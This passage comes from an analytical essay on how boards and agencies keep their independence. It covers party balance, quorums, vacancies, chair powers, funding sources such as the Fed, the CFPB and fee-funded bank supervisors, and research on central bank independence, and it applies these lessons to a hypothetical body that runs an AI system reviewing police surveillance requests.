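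*Partisan Balance with Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) examined the political donations of 578 people whom six presidents appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. It scored each person from −2, for the most liberal donors, to 2, for the most conservative. The average gap between appointees from the president's own party and those from the other party grew from 0.8 points under Jimmy Carter to 1.9 under Barack Obama. By the 2000s, Democrats appointed by a Republican president held almost the same views as Democrats appointed by a Democratic president.

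The gap was no wider when the president's opponents controlled the Senate. Feinstein and Hemel therefore think the main cause is that liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats have become scarce, so presidents can't find sympathetic members of the other party. Donations are an imperfect guide to opinions, and they had no scores for a fifth of the appointees, but neither problem seems likely to explain such a large change over time.

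Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, measured how long members of the other party delay a new president's control of a commission. They studied 12 commissions from Warren Harding's presidency (beginning in 1921) to George W. Bush's. A new president's party gained a majority after nine or ten months on average, but it took 26 months before the president had personally appointed a majority. When the White House changed parties, the new president's party took 13 to 14 months to gain a majority, compared with one or two when the same party kept it. Opposition members lengthened the wait by staying longer. They left about four and a half months before their terms expired, while members from the new president's party left 11 months early.

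Stronger party loyalty has made minority members more genuine opponents of the president and majority members more reliable supporters. Devins and Lewis conclude that once a president's party has a majority, he has more influence over these commissions than ever. Feinstein and Hemel point out that party-balance rules may even help a new president gain that majority sooner. Without such a rule, a president could fill all five seats with allies, and a successor from the other party would have to replace three of them. Under a three-two rule, the successor's party usually already holds two seats and needs only one more.

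The minority can still dissent, warn legislators and make the majority defend its reasoning. This is useful, but only if the parties disagree. If both wanted the surveillance system to flag fewer requests, a balanced board would give little protection.

### Taking away the quorum

A quorum is the minimum number of members a board needs to act. It stops two or three members from deciding for a large board, but it also lets a president halt the board by emptying enough seats.

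In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed members of several American boards within days of taking office. Together with resignations, retirements and expired terms, the dismissals that year left at least five boards without a quorum:

| Board | What it does | Seats | Quorum | Members left when it lost its quorum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Labor Relations Board | Decides disputes between employers and unions | 5 | 3 | 2 |
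| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Reviews the government's counter-terrorism surveillance | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Enforces laws against discrimination at work | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | Hears civil servants' appeals against dismissal | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Federal Election Commission | Enforces campaign finance law | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) already had two empty seats, so Trump ended its quorum by dismissing just one member, Gwynne Wilcox. The remaining two could no longer settle objections to union elections or decide unfair labour practice cases, according to Taft's *Agency Update* (2025). In August another member's term ended. The NLRB has no holdover rule like the Fed's, so he had to leave, and one member remained. The quorum returned on 7 January 2026, when two of Trump's nominees took office,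 according to the NLRB's *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members* (2026). By then, an employer facing a complaint had gained most of a year's delay, whatever the merits of the case.

The privacy board is the closest of the five to the invented surveillance-review system. Congress created it to check whether counter-terrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. Trump removed its three Democrats, which left one Republican and an empty seat. Without a quorum, the board could no longer start new projects or issue reports in its own name, though staff could continue existing projects. The surveillance programmes continued as before. When a board that oversees the government loses its quorum, the government avoids scrutiny that it would otherwise have needed votes on the board to block.

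Vacancies can stop a board from acting, just as dismissals can. Devins and Lewis recount that in late 2007 the Federal Election Commission was about to lose its quorum because senators couldn't agree on a package of nominees. The Consumer Product Safety Commission couldn't issue new rules that year because one of its three seats was empty.

A lower quorum creates the opposite problem. The Federal Trade Commission counts its quorum from the members in office, not from its five seats. When Trump dismissed its two Democrats, the commission kept working with members of only one party. A quorum based on all the seats would have guarded against that, but it would also have let the president stop the commission from acting.

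A better solution would be to choose substitutes in advance. A law could require each appointer to name a reserve member at the start of a term. The reserve would take the seat if it fell vacant and serve until a permanent successor arrived. She would need the same protection from dismissal as the other members, or the president could remove her too.

### Leaving the minority's seats empty

Party-balance rules cap the number of seats one party may hold, but they rarely require anyone to fill the minority's seats. If the cap is three, a commission with three members from one party and two empty seats complies. After the dismissals at the Federal Trade Commission, Trump left the Democrats' seats vacant, and *Trump v. Slaughter* means later presidents can do the same, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

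The NLRB is an exception. Its party balance rests on custom rather than statute, yet Trump nominated David Prouty, a Democrat whom Joe Biden had first appointed, for a second term. The Senate confirmed him in August 2026, on the same day as a third Republican, James Macy. The three Republicans could have formed a quorum without Prouty, so the need for one doesn't explain his return.

The NLRB's members also kept to their custom of not overturning important earlier rulings without three votes in favour. From January to August 2026 Republicans had a two-to-one majority, but they left several Biden-era rulings in place because of this custom, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). With Macy in office, they have the three votes they need. They had to wait only a few months for him, so the episode is weak evidence about whether such a custom would hold if no third vote were coming.

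Devins (2026), in *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, argues that political give-and-take matters more than Congress's design of an agency or the Supreme Court's rulings on dismissals. The two boards fit his view, since the seats that a statute was meant to balance are empty and the one that custom protected is full. But a legislature can still discourage presidents from leaving seats empty. It could bar the president from filling a majority seat while a minority seat has been vacant for longer, or let the minority's leaders in the legislature fill a minority seat that has been vacant for six months. American constitutional law might not allow the second remedy for a board with executive power, but many other countries could adopt it.

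### Adding and refilling seats

A government with three allies on a board of seven needs only two new seats to gain a majority of five out of nine. Franklin Roosevelt tried this with the Supreme Court in 1937, when he asked Congress for up to six extra justices, but Congress refused. Devins and Lewis note that *Humphrey's Executor* was one of the rulings that had angered him. Adding seats is harder than leaving them empty because it usually takes a new law.

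Hungary's government took control of its central bank's rate-setting council mainly by filling seats as terms expired. The council's seven members were Governor András Simor, his two deputies, and four outsiders whose terms all ended in March 2011. Simor had the right to nominate two of the outsiders, but parliament's new majority removed that right a few months earlier and then filled all four seats. A law passed in December 2011 also allowed a third deputy governor and a larger council, although the four new members were already a majority.

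In August 2012 they outvoted Simor and his deputies four to three and cut the main interest rate from 7 per cent to 6.75. Further monthly cuts brought it to 5.25 per cent by the end of Simor's term in March 2013. Inflation fell below the bank's target that year, so the cuts may have been reasonable. But parliament had gained a majority without dismissing anyone, because four terms ended on the same date and parliament could change who made the nominations.

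A law could guard against both methods by delaying any new seat, or any change in who fills an existing one, until after the next election, so that the government making the change would not know who would benefit from it.

### Concentrating power in the chair

On most American commissions the president chooses the chair from among the members, so he doesn't have to wait for a vacancy if a member of his party is already on the board. Trump made James Murphy chair of the NLRB in March 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Republicans Gain 3-1 Majority on National Labor Relations Board* (2026). On many commissions the chair hires senior staff, directs their work and decides what the members will vote on.

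A board offers much less protection if its chair controls the agenda. In the earlier calculation, each member of a seven-member board had a 20 per cent risk of capture and four votes were needed to act, so an outside group could block a decision 3.3 per cent of the time. If nothing can reach a vote without the chair's consent, the group can block a decision by capturing either the chair or four of the other six members. Its chance of blocking then rises to 21.4 per cent, slightly higher than the 20 per cent for an agency with a single head.

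Chairs can also dominate by reputation and habit. Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea, cited by Blinder and Morgan, estimated that the views of Arthur Burns, who led the Fed in the 1970s, counted for about as much as those of all the other committee members combined. Mervyn King, by contrast, let his committee outvote him when he was governor of the Bank of England, partly to show that a governor could be outvoted.

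The Berkeley experiment found no sign that groups need leadership, which is one argument for a powerful chair. In half of the sessions, the best individual player became leader, with double pay, a casting vote and the job of announcing the group's decisions. Those groups did no better than groups without a leader. Leading strangers for less than an hour as a student has little in common with governing a central bank, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from leadership on a real board. But it suggests that a board could safely limit its chair's formal powers, for example by letting any two members put an item to a vote and giving every member direct access to the staff.

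## Independent funding

Even well-protected board members can't do much without staff, offices and computers. In the surveillance example, a minister who can't dismiss the chair could cut the board's budget by a third and say that every department has to save money. The board would keep all seven votes, but it might have nobody left to test updates before voting on them.

### Four sources of money

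An appropriation is a law that permits the government to spend public money on a stated purpose. Most American agencies need a new one every year. Legislators can refuse it without giving a reason, and they can aim a cut at a single activity. In 1996 Congress took $2.6 million from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, whose injury centre had spent that amount on gun research the year before. An agency can also lose money because of a dispute unrelated to its work. In November 2026 budget talks in Congress had stalled over the overall level of spending and the war in Iran, and a federal shutdown was becoming more likely, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). Yearly votes do have the advantage of making the agency regularly explain its spending to elected politicians.

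A public body funded by income from its own assets doesn't depend on a yearly budget vote, but few bodies other than central banks own enough assets to cover their expenses. Fees on regulated firms also keep coming in during budget disputes, but the regulator's income then comes from firms it may need to punish.

An endowment is a sum that a body invests to fund itself from the returns. If an operating body costs $50 million a year and can safely spend 4 per cent of its endowment each year, it needs $1.25 billion at the start. Few legislatures would hand over 25 years' budget at once. An endowment also suits steady costs better than growing ones. If, after inflation, the investments earn 4 per cent a year and the body's costs grow by 10 per cent a year, the money runs out after about 16 years.

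| Source | Who can cut it | How fast | Likely pretext |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly appropriation | Legislators, or a deadlock among them | Within a year | Savings, or none |
| Own assets | Legislators, by changing the law; financial markets | Months or years | The surplus is too large, or the body has made losses |
| Fees on regulated firms | Whoever approves the fees; firms that can leave | At the next fee review, or when a large firm leaves | The burden on business |
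| Endowment | Legislators, by changing the law; financial markets | Usually years | The money is sitting idle |

### How the Federal Reserve pays for itself

The Federal Reserve doesn't need appropriations. Its twelve regional banks earn interest on government bonds and other securities, which the Fed can buy with money it creates, and they charge commercial banks for services. This income pays the system's costs and a dividend to the commercial banks that hold the regional banks' shares. The regional banks can keep a surplus up to a legal limit and must send the rest to the Treasury, which received about $109 billion in 2021.

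The Fed sets its own budget, so a president who dislikes its interest rates can't respond by cutting its staff. But Congress can still take its surplus, and in 2015 it moved about $19 billion of it to a fund for roads and public transport.

The Fed also pays interest on the balances that commercial banks keep with it. When it raised rates in 2022 to fight inflation, these payments soon exceeded the income from its older, lower-yielding bonds, and it lost about $114 billion in 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that the Fed responds to such losses by stopping its payments to the Treasury and recording the shortfall as a "deferred asset", which it works off from later profits before the payments resume. By November 2025 the deferred asset was almost $244 billion. The Fed was therefore able to raise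 rates without asking anyone to cover its losses, whereas a company might have had to ask its owners for money.

Losses can still weaken a central bank politically. In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed that Congress stop the Fed from paying interest on banks' balances, which he presented as a way to save money. The ban would also have taken away the Fed's main tool for controlling interest rates.

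Needing new capital is worse, because the central bank must ask politicians for it. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, lost about 81 billion kronor in 2022, mostly because the bonds it had bought fell in value. Under Swedish law it must ask parliament for money if its capital falls too low. In 2024 it asked for almost 44 billion kronor and got 25 billion. Nobody has shown that parliament wanted different interest rates in return, but the request gave it an opportunity to ask for them.

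A central bank that makes losses doesn't always need money from the government. The central banks of Chile and the Czech Republic have operated for years with debts larger than their assets, because a central bank can create money to pay bills in its own currency. This becomes dangerous when the losses are so large that creating enough money to cover them would push up prices. A body operating a protective AI system can't create money, so it would have to ask ministers for funds much sooner.

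### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a test of whether an agency without its own assets can rely on another institution's income. Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis to protect borrowers and other customers of financial firms. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve must transfer to the bureau each quarter, from the Fed's "combined earnings", the amount the bureau's director determines to be "reasonably necessary". The Act capped the yearly total at 12 per cent of the Fed's operating expenses in 2009, adjusted for inflation. Congress didn't have to vote on the money again, and the Fed had no right to refuse a request below the cap.

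The first serious legal challenge to this arrangement came from payday lenders, who make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. They argued that it violated the Constitution, which allows the government to spend money only under appropriations made by law. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 2024 by seven votes to two, in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which the government may spend it, so it doesn't have to expire each year. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected in dissent that the bureau could draw money indefinitely without returning to Congress.

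The ruling secured the arrangement against lawsuits from lenders, but Congress could still change the law. In July 2025 it cut the cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent in a large tax and spending act, which Republicans passed under a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The bureau could request at most $466.8 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *Fed Transfers Funds To CFPB For Agency Operations*. The 12 per cent cap would have allowed about $862 million.

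### A director who wouldn't ask

The bureau's own head posed the more unusual threat. On 8 February 2025, the day after Donald Trump made him acting director, Russell Vought asked the Fed for $0 for the next quarter, reasoning that the bureau could run on its reserves. The statute partly supported him, since it requires the director to take into account money left over from the previous period. In October he said in an interview that he wanted to close the bureau and would probably succeed within two or three months.

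By November the bureau's reserves were running low, and Vought needed another reason not to ask the Fed for money. He had requested an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits after interest costs. The Fed had been making losses on that measure since 2022, so on this reading the bureau had nothing to draw on. Vought told Trump and Congress that the bureau would need a new appropriation, and the government told a court that it didn't know whether Congress would provide one.

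The legal argument had some supporters outside the government. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) argued that letting the bureau draw on a loss-making Fed creates a constitutional problem over Congress's control of spending. But the Fed had kept paying the bureau during three years of losses, and nobody at either institution had treated this as unlawful. Ann Aiken, a federal judge in Oregon, later pointed out that the opinion subtracted the Fed's interest costs from its revenue but none of its other expenses. She added that the opinion's reading would make the bureau's budget depend on movements in interest rates. Congress seems unlikely to have wanted a consumer regulator to close whenever the Fed raised rates to fight inflation.

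Judge Amy Berman Jackson was the first to rule on it. In March 2025 she had ordered the government to keep the bureau running while its employees' union and several non-profit organisations sued over the attempt to dismantle it. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), issued on 30 December, she held that earnings meant everything the Fed takes in and that refusing to ask for money would violate her order. The government had warned of a "lapse" in funding, but she found that nothing had lapsed and that any shortfall would be the intended result of choices by Vought and the bureau.

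Ten days later Vought requested $145 million, a little more than half of what the bureau had previously needed for a quarter, according to The MortgagePoint's *Vought Requests $145M in Federal Reserve Funding for CFPB* (2026). On 30 March 2026 he requested $75.8 million for the following quarter. He told the Fed he was asking because of the injunction and thought the bureau could do its legal duties with much less. The two requests totaled $220.8 million, less than the $248.9 million the bureau had received in the last three months of 2024, before Trump took office.

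Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, rejected the government's reading in March 2026, as did Judge Aiken in September. Both also held that the director has a duty to request money. The government had argued in its *Defendants' Opposition to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that the statute contains no specific and unequivocal command to do so. This was its better argument, because the statute requires the Fed to pay but only implies that a director will ask. Aiken inferred the duty from that structure. She also held that Vought had taken over Congress's power to decide how public money is spent, according to the National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*.

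The rulings leave a large gap because Congress set a maximum for the bureau's funding but no minimum, and the statute lets the director decide how much is necessary. Davila ordered the government to keep requesting "the amount determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary" (quoted in Mondaq's *Federal judge rules CFPB must continue to ask Federal Reserve for funds*). A director who thinks the bureau should barely exist can comply by asking for very little. Jackson's order to keep the bureau working provided some protection against that, but it is a temporary measure in an unfinished case, whereas the cap is permanent law.

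### The bureau's position now

Vought left in August 2026, and the bureau's chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, became acting director, as Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits*. In December, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations of financial firms and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case since adopting its new priorities, compared with eight to 56 a year in the past. Its staff had shrunk by 679 people, or almost 40 per cent, between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures. Its leaders want to cut the workforce by 67 per cent, but that plan is still before the courts.

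The bureau did less partly because its leaders chose to, which they said would reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of their authority. They could have made much the same choice with a full budget, but the lower cap will also limit any successor who wants to rebuild. In June, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee proposed a bill to restore and lock in the old funding (Berry, 2026, *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding*). In September, two senior House Republicans introduced a bill that would make the bureau depend on yearly appropriations (Jarvis, 2026, *GOP Bill Would Alter CFPB Funding, Curb Enforcement*).

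Dodd-Frank was designed to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding from hostile legislators, and probably from hostile lenders, but it relied on the director to want the money. It also protected the director from dismissal. After the Supreme Court removed that protection in *Seila Law*, a president could put someone in charge who wanted the bureau closed. Funding that an agency's head must request is therefore secure only if that person wants the agency to have it.

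### When the regulated firms pay

Dependence on fees can change a regulator's conduct even if its head wants the agency to succeed. Two of the main American bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), were funded by fees from the banks they supervised. A supervisor in that position may hesitate to restrain a bank whose fees it needs.

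This is difficult to test by comparing banks that pay high fees with banks that pay low ones, because fees rise with size and large banks differ from small ones in many other ways. In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, the economists Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela used the supervisors' fee schedules, which charge each bank according to its assets, at rates that change at fixed sizes. These rules create differences in fees that don't reflect how risky a particular bank is. Kisin and Manela found that higher fees went with more lenient supervision and greater risk-taking by banks. Their theory predicts this mainly when the supervisor's budget is tight, since a supervisor with plenty of money has less to lose by annoying a bank. The study infers leniency from what banks did, so it can't show what any supervisor was thinking.

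The OTS supervised thrifts, which are savings banks that lend mainly to home buyers. A thrift that disliked its supervisor could apply to become another kind of bank, and would then pay its fees to a different supervisor. Lenders could also switch to the OTS, as Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, did in March 2007 when it left other federal supervisors.

Washington Mutual was the largest thrift regulated by the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) and provided 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue. A Senate subcommittee found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, many in its mortgage lending, but that the agency had rarely forced the bank to correct them. In an email, the agency's director described the bank's chief executive as his largest constituent in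 terms of assets. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, and it remains the largest bank failure in American history.

The examiners evidently saw the problems, so the failure lay with their superiors, who decided what to do about the findings. How much fees were to blame is less clear. Many regulators at the time believed that banks could manage their own risks, and a supervisor of mortgage lenders was bound to suffer when house prices fell. Taking away a firm's choice of regulator also removes only one reason for leniency. Britain's Financial Services Authority relied on fees from firms that had no other regulator to choose, yet it failed to notice how fragile the mortgage bank Northern Rock was before its collapse in 2007.

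Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act and gave most of its work to the Comptroller. The Act also limited when a bank in serious trouble with one supervisor could switch to another.

### Pooled and compulsory levies

A regulator can take money from an industry without depending on any one firm. The levy has to be compulsory, so that no firm can threaten to leave. The money should go into a common pool, and the formula for each firm's share should not depend on how the regulator has treated that firm. If a firm that paid 15 per cent of the total closes, the others' payments rise by about 18 per cent and the regulator's budget stays the same.

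Since 2002, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects company auditors, has received most of its money from a compulsory levy on publicly traded companies, based on their market value, and on stockbrokers. The audit firms it inspects pay relatively little. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the board's budget, so political pressure can still reach the board through the commission.

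Voluntary contributions are much worse for independence. In 2001 the international body that sets accounting standards asked Enron, an energy company that collapsed later that year, for $500,000 over five years. Enron's auditor wrote in an email that an Enron executive wanted to know whether the money would bring better access to the people writing the standards. Even if a donation had brought no better access, an accountant who heard about it might reasonably have trusted the standards less.

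A protective AI system that watches the government raises a different difficulty, because the regulated party is the state. If police forces paid a fee for each surveillance request, the operating body would lose income whenever the police asked for less surveillance. A levy on companies that supply police technology is an alternative, but those companies might also be bidding to supply the AI system. General taxation may well be the safest source, provided that ministers don't decide each year how much the body gets.

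### Writing the payment into law

The law could set the funding by formula. In the surveillance example, it might give the operating body €20 million a year, adjusted for inflation, plus €100 for each request above 100,000. If the police sent 150,000 requests, the body would receive €25 million, so they couldn't overwhelm it by sending more than it could afford to check. The €20 million would be a guaranteed minimum, which the CFPB lacked. The body would gain from additional requests, but it couldn't make the police send them. Legislators would need to review the formula every few years, because the cost of running AI systems changes quickly and the formula could soon provide too much or too little.

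A reserve helps if a government stops the payments or changes the formula. With €40 million saved, a body that spends €20 million a year could operate for two years with no income, or four years on half its income. That might be long enough to reach an election or a court ruling. But Vought cited the CFPB's reserve as his first reason not to ask for money, and Congress took part of the Fed's surplus because it was available. The law should therefore prevent savings below a stated limit from reducing the next payment, and allow only the board to spend them.

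The treasury should pay on a fixed date without waiting for the head to request the money. If the board thinks the amount is too large, it could vote to return some of it and publish its reasons. A minister who withheld the money would then break an explicit duty. Such a duty is easier to prove in court than the CFPB's duty to request funds, which judges had to infer.

Someone also needs the right to sue. At the CFPB, the employees' union, non-profit organisations and a group of states sued because the bureau's own leaders would not. The surveillance law could give that right to any board member and to lawyers or journalists whose records the police might request. The law would also need to cover money that the agency receives but doesn't spend, since a chair who wanted the system to fail could accept every payment without hiring anyone.

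## How legal independence has held up under political pressure

A single dispute, such as the one over Lisa Cook, can show how a legal protection works or fails, but not how often. Economists have therefore spent more than 30 years scoring central bank laws for independence and comparing the scores with governors' time in office and inflation. There is less research on other agencies, partly because few have an outcome as easy to measure as inflation.

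### Scoring a statute

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) introduced the index that most later studies use or adapt. It rates the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on 16 criteria, each scored from 0 for the least independence to 1 for the most. A law's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on these criteria.

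| Part of the law | Share of the score | What earns full marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The governor's appointment, term, dismissal and other jobs | 20% | A term of over eight years, an appointment by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal and no other government post |
| Who makes policy and who wins a dispute | 15% | The bank makes policy alone and has the last word on its own goals |
| The bank's objectives | 15% | Stable prices come first, and the bank prevails if the government disagrees |
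| Limits on lending to the government | 50% | No lending, or lending only on strict terms that the bank controls |

Under American law, the chair of the Federal Reserve serves a four-year term, which scores 0.25 on the index by Cukierman and colleagues. Removal for cause fits the entry for dismissal "only for reasons not related to policy", which scores 0.83. The Federal Reserve Act requires governors to give the board their entire time, so a coder would probably score the rule on other jobs as 1. The scale has no entry for a president who needs the Senate's consent to appoint the chair, so the coder must decide whether that is closer to a choice by the executive (0) or by the legislature (0.5). The four scores average 0.52 in the first case and 0.65 in the second. Cukierman and colleagues gave the United States 0.48 overall for the 1980s, the fifth-highest score among 21 industrial countries.

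If Congress let the president dismiss Fed governors at will, the Fed's mark for dismissal would drop from 0.83 to 0. That mark makes up only a twentieth of the total, so losing the protection that Lisa Cook went to court over would lower the overall score by only about 0.04, to about 0.44, the same as Ireland's. The score also would not have changed when Stephen Miran voted on interest rates while on leave from a White House job, because the rule on governors holding other jobs stayed the same.

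The index counts a government's power to override the central bank as a weakness. A law that gives the government the final decision in a dispute, but requires it to follow a procedure and allows the bank to protest, scores only 0.2 out of 1 for dispute resolution. Canada's directive power is of this kind, so it scores low even though the directive is published.

Later researchers have widened the coverage. *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023 and records whether each reform raised or lowered independence. Romelli's *Data on Central Bank Independence* scores 155 central banks on 42 criteria, in some cases going back to 1923. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand, 2024), from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), adds three things that the 1992 index leaves out: the make-up of the board,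 the bank's finances and its control of its own budget. Adrian and colleagues set the weights by surveying 87 people, most of them central bank governors and senior lawyers. They know which rules matter in a dispute, but they have an interest in calling their own protections essential.

Central banks' legal independence is still growing. *Central Bank Independence: An Update* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) cites figures from Romelli showing that reforms after 2016 strengthened it in 35 cases and weakened it in seven. But legal independence tends to fall when populism rises within a country, according to SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence*.

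### Counting governors

Governments can ignore a law, so Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each central bank changed its governor. They suspected that independence is much weaker when a bank changes governors more often than once every four to five years (a turnover rate of 0.2 to 0.25 a year), because governors then tend to leave sooner than governments do.

| Country | Legal score, 1980s | Changes of governor per year, 1980s | Average yearly inflation, 1980s |
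| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3% |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.4 | 51% |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | 318% |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Belgium | 0.17 | 0.2 | 5% |

Across all the countries studied, central banks' scores for legal independence had practically no correlation with how often their governors were replaced. Turkey's central bank law scored almost as high as America's. Argentina's law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and between 1950 and 1989 they lasted about 13 months on average.

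Low turnover among governors can also be a misleading sign of independence, because a governor who always obeys the government may keep her job for decades. Iceland changed its governor once in 29 years. Cukierman and colleagues thought the long tenures there and in Denmark, Norway and Britain were likely due in part to compliance.

### Independence and inflation

In the best-known early study, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries. Those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and their economies grew no more slowly. The finding helped persuade many governments to change their central bank laws, although the sample was small and the countries differed in many other ways.

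Cukierman and colleagues found that more legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors was a better guide, and inflation was higher where governors were replaced more often. The most likely explanation is that a law protecting the bank restrains a government only where courts, legislators or voters would punish it for breaking the law.

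Even in rich countries, it is uncertain whether central bank independence causes low inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* points out that a country may create an independent central bank because it already wants stable prices. Romelli (2021) found that countries tend to strengthen independence after periods of high inflation. Some of that inflation would have passed anyway, so simply comparing the years before and after a reform will overstate the law's effect. He also found that countries receiving an IMF loan were more likely to reform. Such loans usually come with demands to cut deficits, and cutting deficits also lowers inflation.

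Public opinion may also explain both the central bank law and low inflation. Many Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, when prices doubled within days, and wanted to prevent another. This gave politicians good reason to write a strict central bank law, but they would have had reason to avoid inflation even without one. Tracking the same country over time removes the effect of attitudes that never change, but not the effect of a change in attitude that causes the reform.

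Garriga (2016), in *Central Bank Independence in the World*, added almost 100 countries that earlier studies had usually overlooked, and found that the links between independence and inflation, unemployment and growth depended heavily on which countries she included.

### Where reform worked

In *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson tried to explain the uneven results by grouping countries according to how tightly other institutions constrained their rulers. Reform had little effect where constraints were strong, which they attributed to those governments already following fairly sensible policies. It also did little where constraints were weak, because rulers could ignore the new law. Inflation fell mainly in the countries in between, where governments were tempted to pursue bad policies but couldn't just ignore the law.

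They also found signs of what they called a seesaw effect. In the countries where reform brought inflation down, government spending tended to rise. A president who can no longer reward supporters with newly printed money may use the budget instead. Similarly, in the surveillance example, if the government can't weaken the system that checks police requests, it could let the police buy location records from a data broker, which requires no request.

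An article from Michigan State University reports that central bank laws have helped to reduce inflation and limit lending to the government even in authoritarian countries. This challenges the finding that laws are useless where constraints on rulers are weak. Both findings could be right if dictators vary in how much they need foreign lenders, who may watch whether a government follows its own central bank law. But a statute seems a poor safeguard against the least constrained rulers.

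### How common pressure is

All these studies infer pressure from its supposed results. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, looked for the pressure itself in analysts' regular reports on each country's politics and economy. For 118 central banks, she recorded every quarter from 2010 to 2018 in which the reports described the government pressing the bank, and whether the bank reportedly resisted or gave in.

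About 10 per cent of the banks faced pressure in an average year. Since 2010, 39 per cent have faced it at least once, according to her summary in Econbrowser's *Political Pressure on Central Banks*. In more than nine out of ten cases, the government wanted easier policy. About one case in seven involved talk of replacing the central banker. Only about one in 25 involved a change to the law, so most of the pressure did not require a vote in parliament.

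Binder found that central banks with strong legal independence still frequently faced political pressure. This doesn't prove that the laws failed, because a government that can give its central bank orders has no need to criticise it in public. Pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation, though high inflation may itself cause disputes over interest rates. Governments with few checks on their power, or little electoral competition, were more likely to apply pressure.

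Analysts can report only the pressure they hear about, so the figures must leave out many private conversations. The public cases are varied. In *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), the seven central banks most often under pressure were those of Angola, Turkey, Argentina, Myanmar, Venezuela, Syria and Japan.

### Nixon and Burns

The best-documented private pressure came from the White House. Richard Nixon believed that tight monetary policy had contributed to his defeat in the 1960 presidential election. In 1970, as president, he made his friend and adviser Arthur Burns chair of the Federal Reserve. At the swearing-in, Nixon said that he respected Burns's independence but hoped Burns would independently conclude that "my views are the ones that should be followed".

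*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses Nixon's secret recordings and Burns's diary to describe how Nixon pressured Burns, the Fed chair. In the autumn of 1971, a year before the election, Burns noted a stern letter from Nixon urging him to expand the money supply. In December, Nixon asked his adviser George Shultz whether they had pushed Burns as far as they could. In February 1972, Nixon heard that Burns was optimistic about the economy, took this as an excuse for not easing, and said, "War is going to be declared if he doesn't come around some." Nixon understood that interest rates take months to affect jobs. He told Burns that he didn't really care what the Fed did in April, because its actions in the weeks before then were what could hurt him in November.

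Burns wrote in his diary that President Nixon would do anything to be re-elected. He also wrote that he had reassured Nixon about the money supply. Interest rates fell, and by one estimate that removes the Fed's normal response to the economy, policy in the last quarter of 1971 was more than 1.5 percentage points looser than conditions justified. Burns's colleagues on the rate-setting committee noticed, and between February 1970 and the election they cast 22 dissenting votes, 20 of them for tighter policy. In the 20 months after the election they cast 17, 12 of them for easier policy.

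None of this evidence includes an admission by Burns that he kept rates low to help Nixon. The economist Robert Hetzel accepts that Nixon pressed Burns, but argues that Burns blamed inflation on things like the power of trade unions and so saw less reason to raise rates. A central banker with that view might have kept rates low under any president. Still, the timing of the dissents makes it hard to believe that the election played no part.

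Burns had almost every protection that this kind of law can offer. His term as a governor ran until 1984, the president could remove him only for cause, he sat on a committee of twelve, and the Fed funded itself. Nixon could still put pressure on him without breaking any of these rules. He could telephone Burns, and if he won the election, he would decide whether Burns got another four years as chair from 1974.

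### Measuring the effect of pressure

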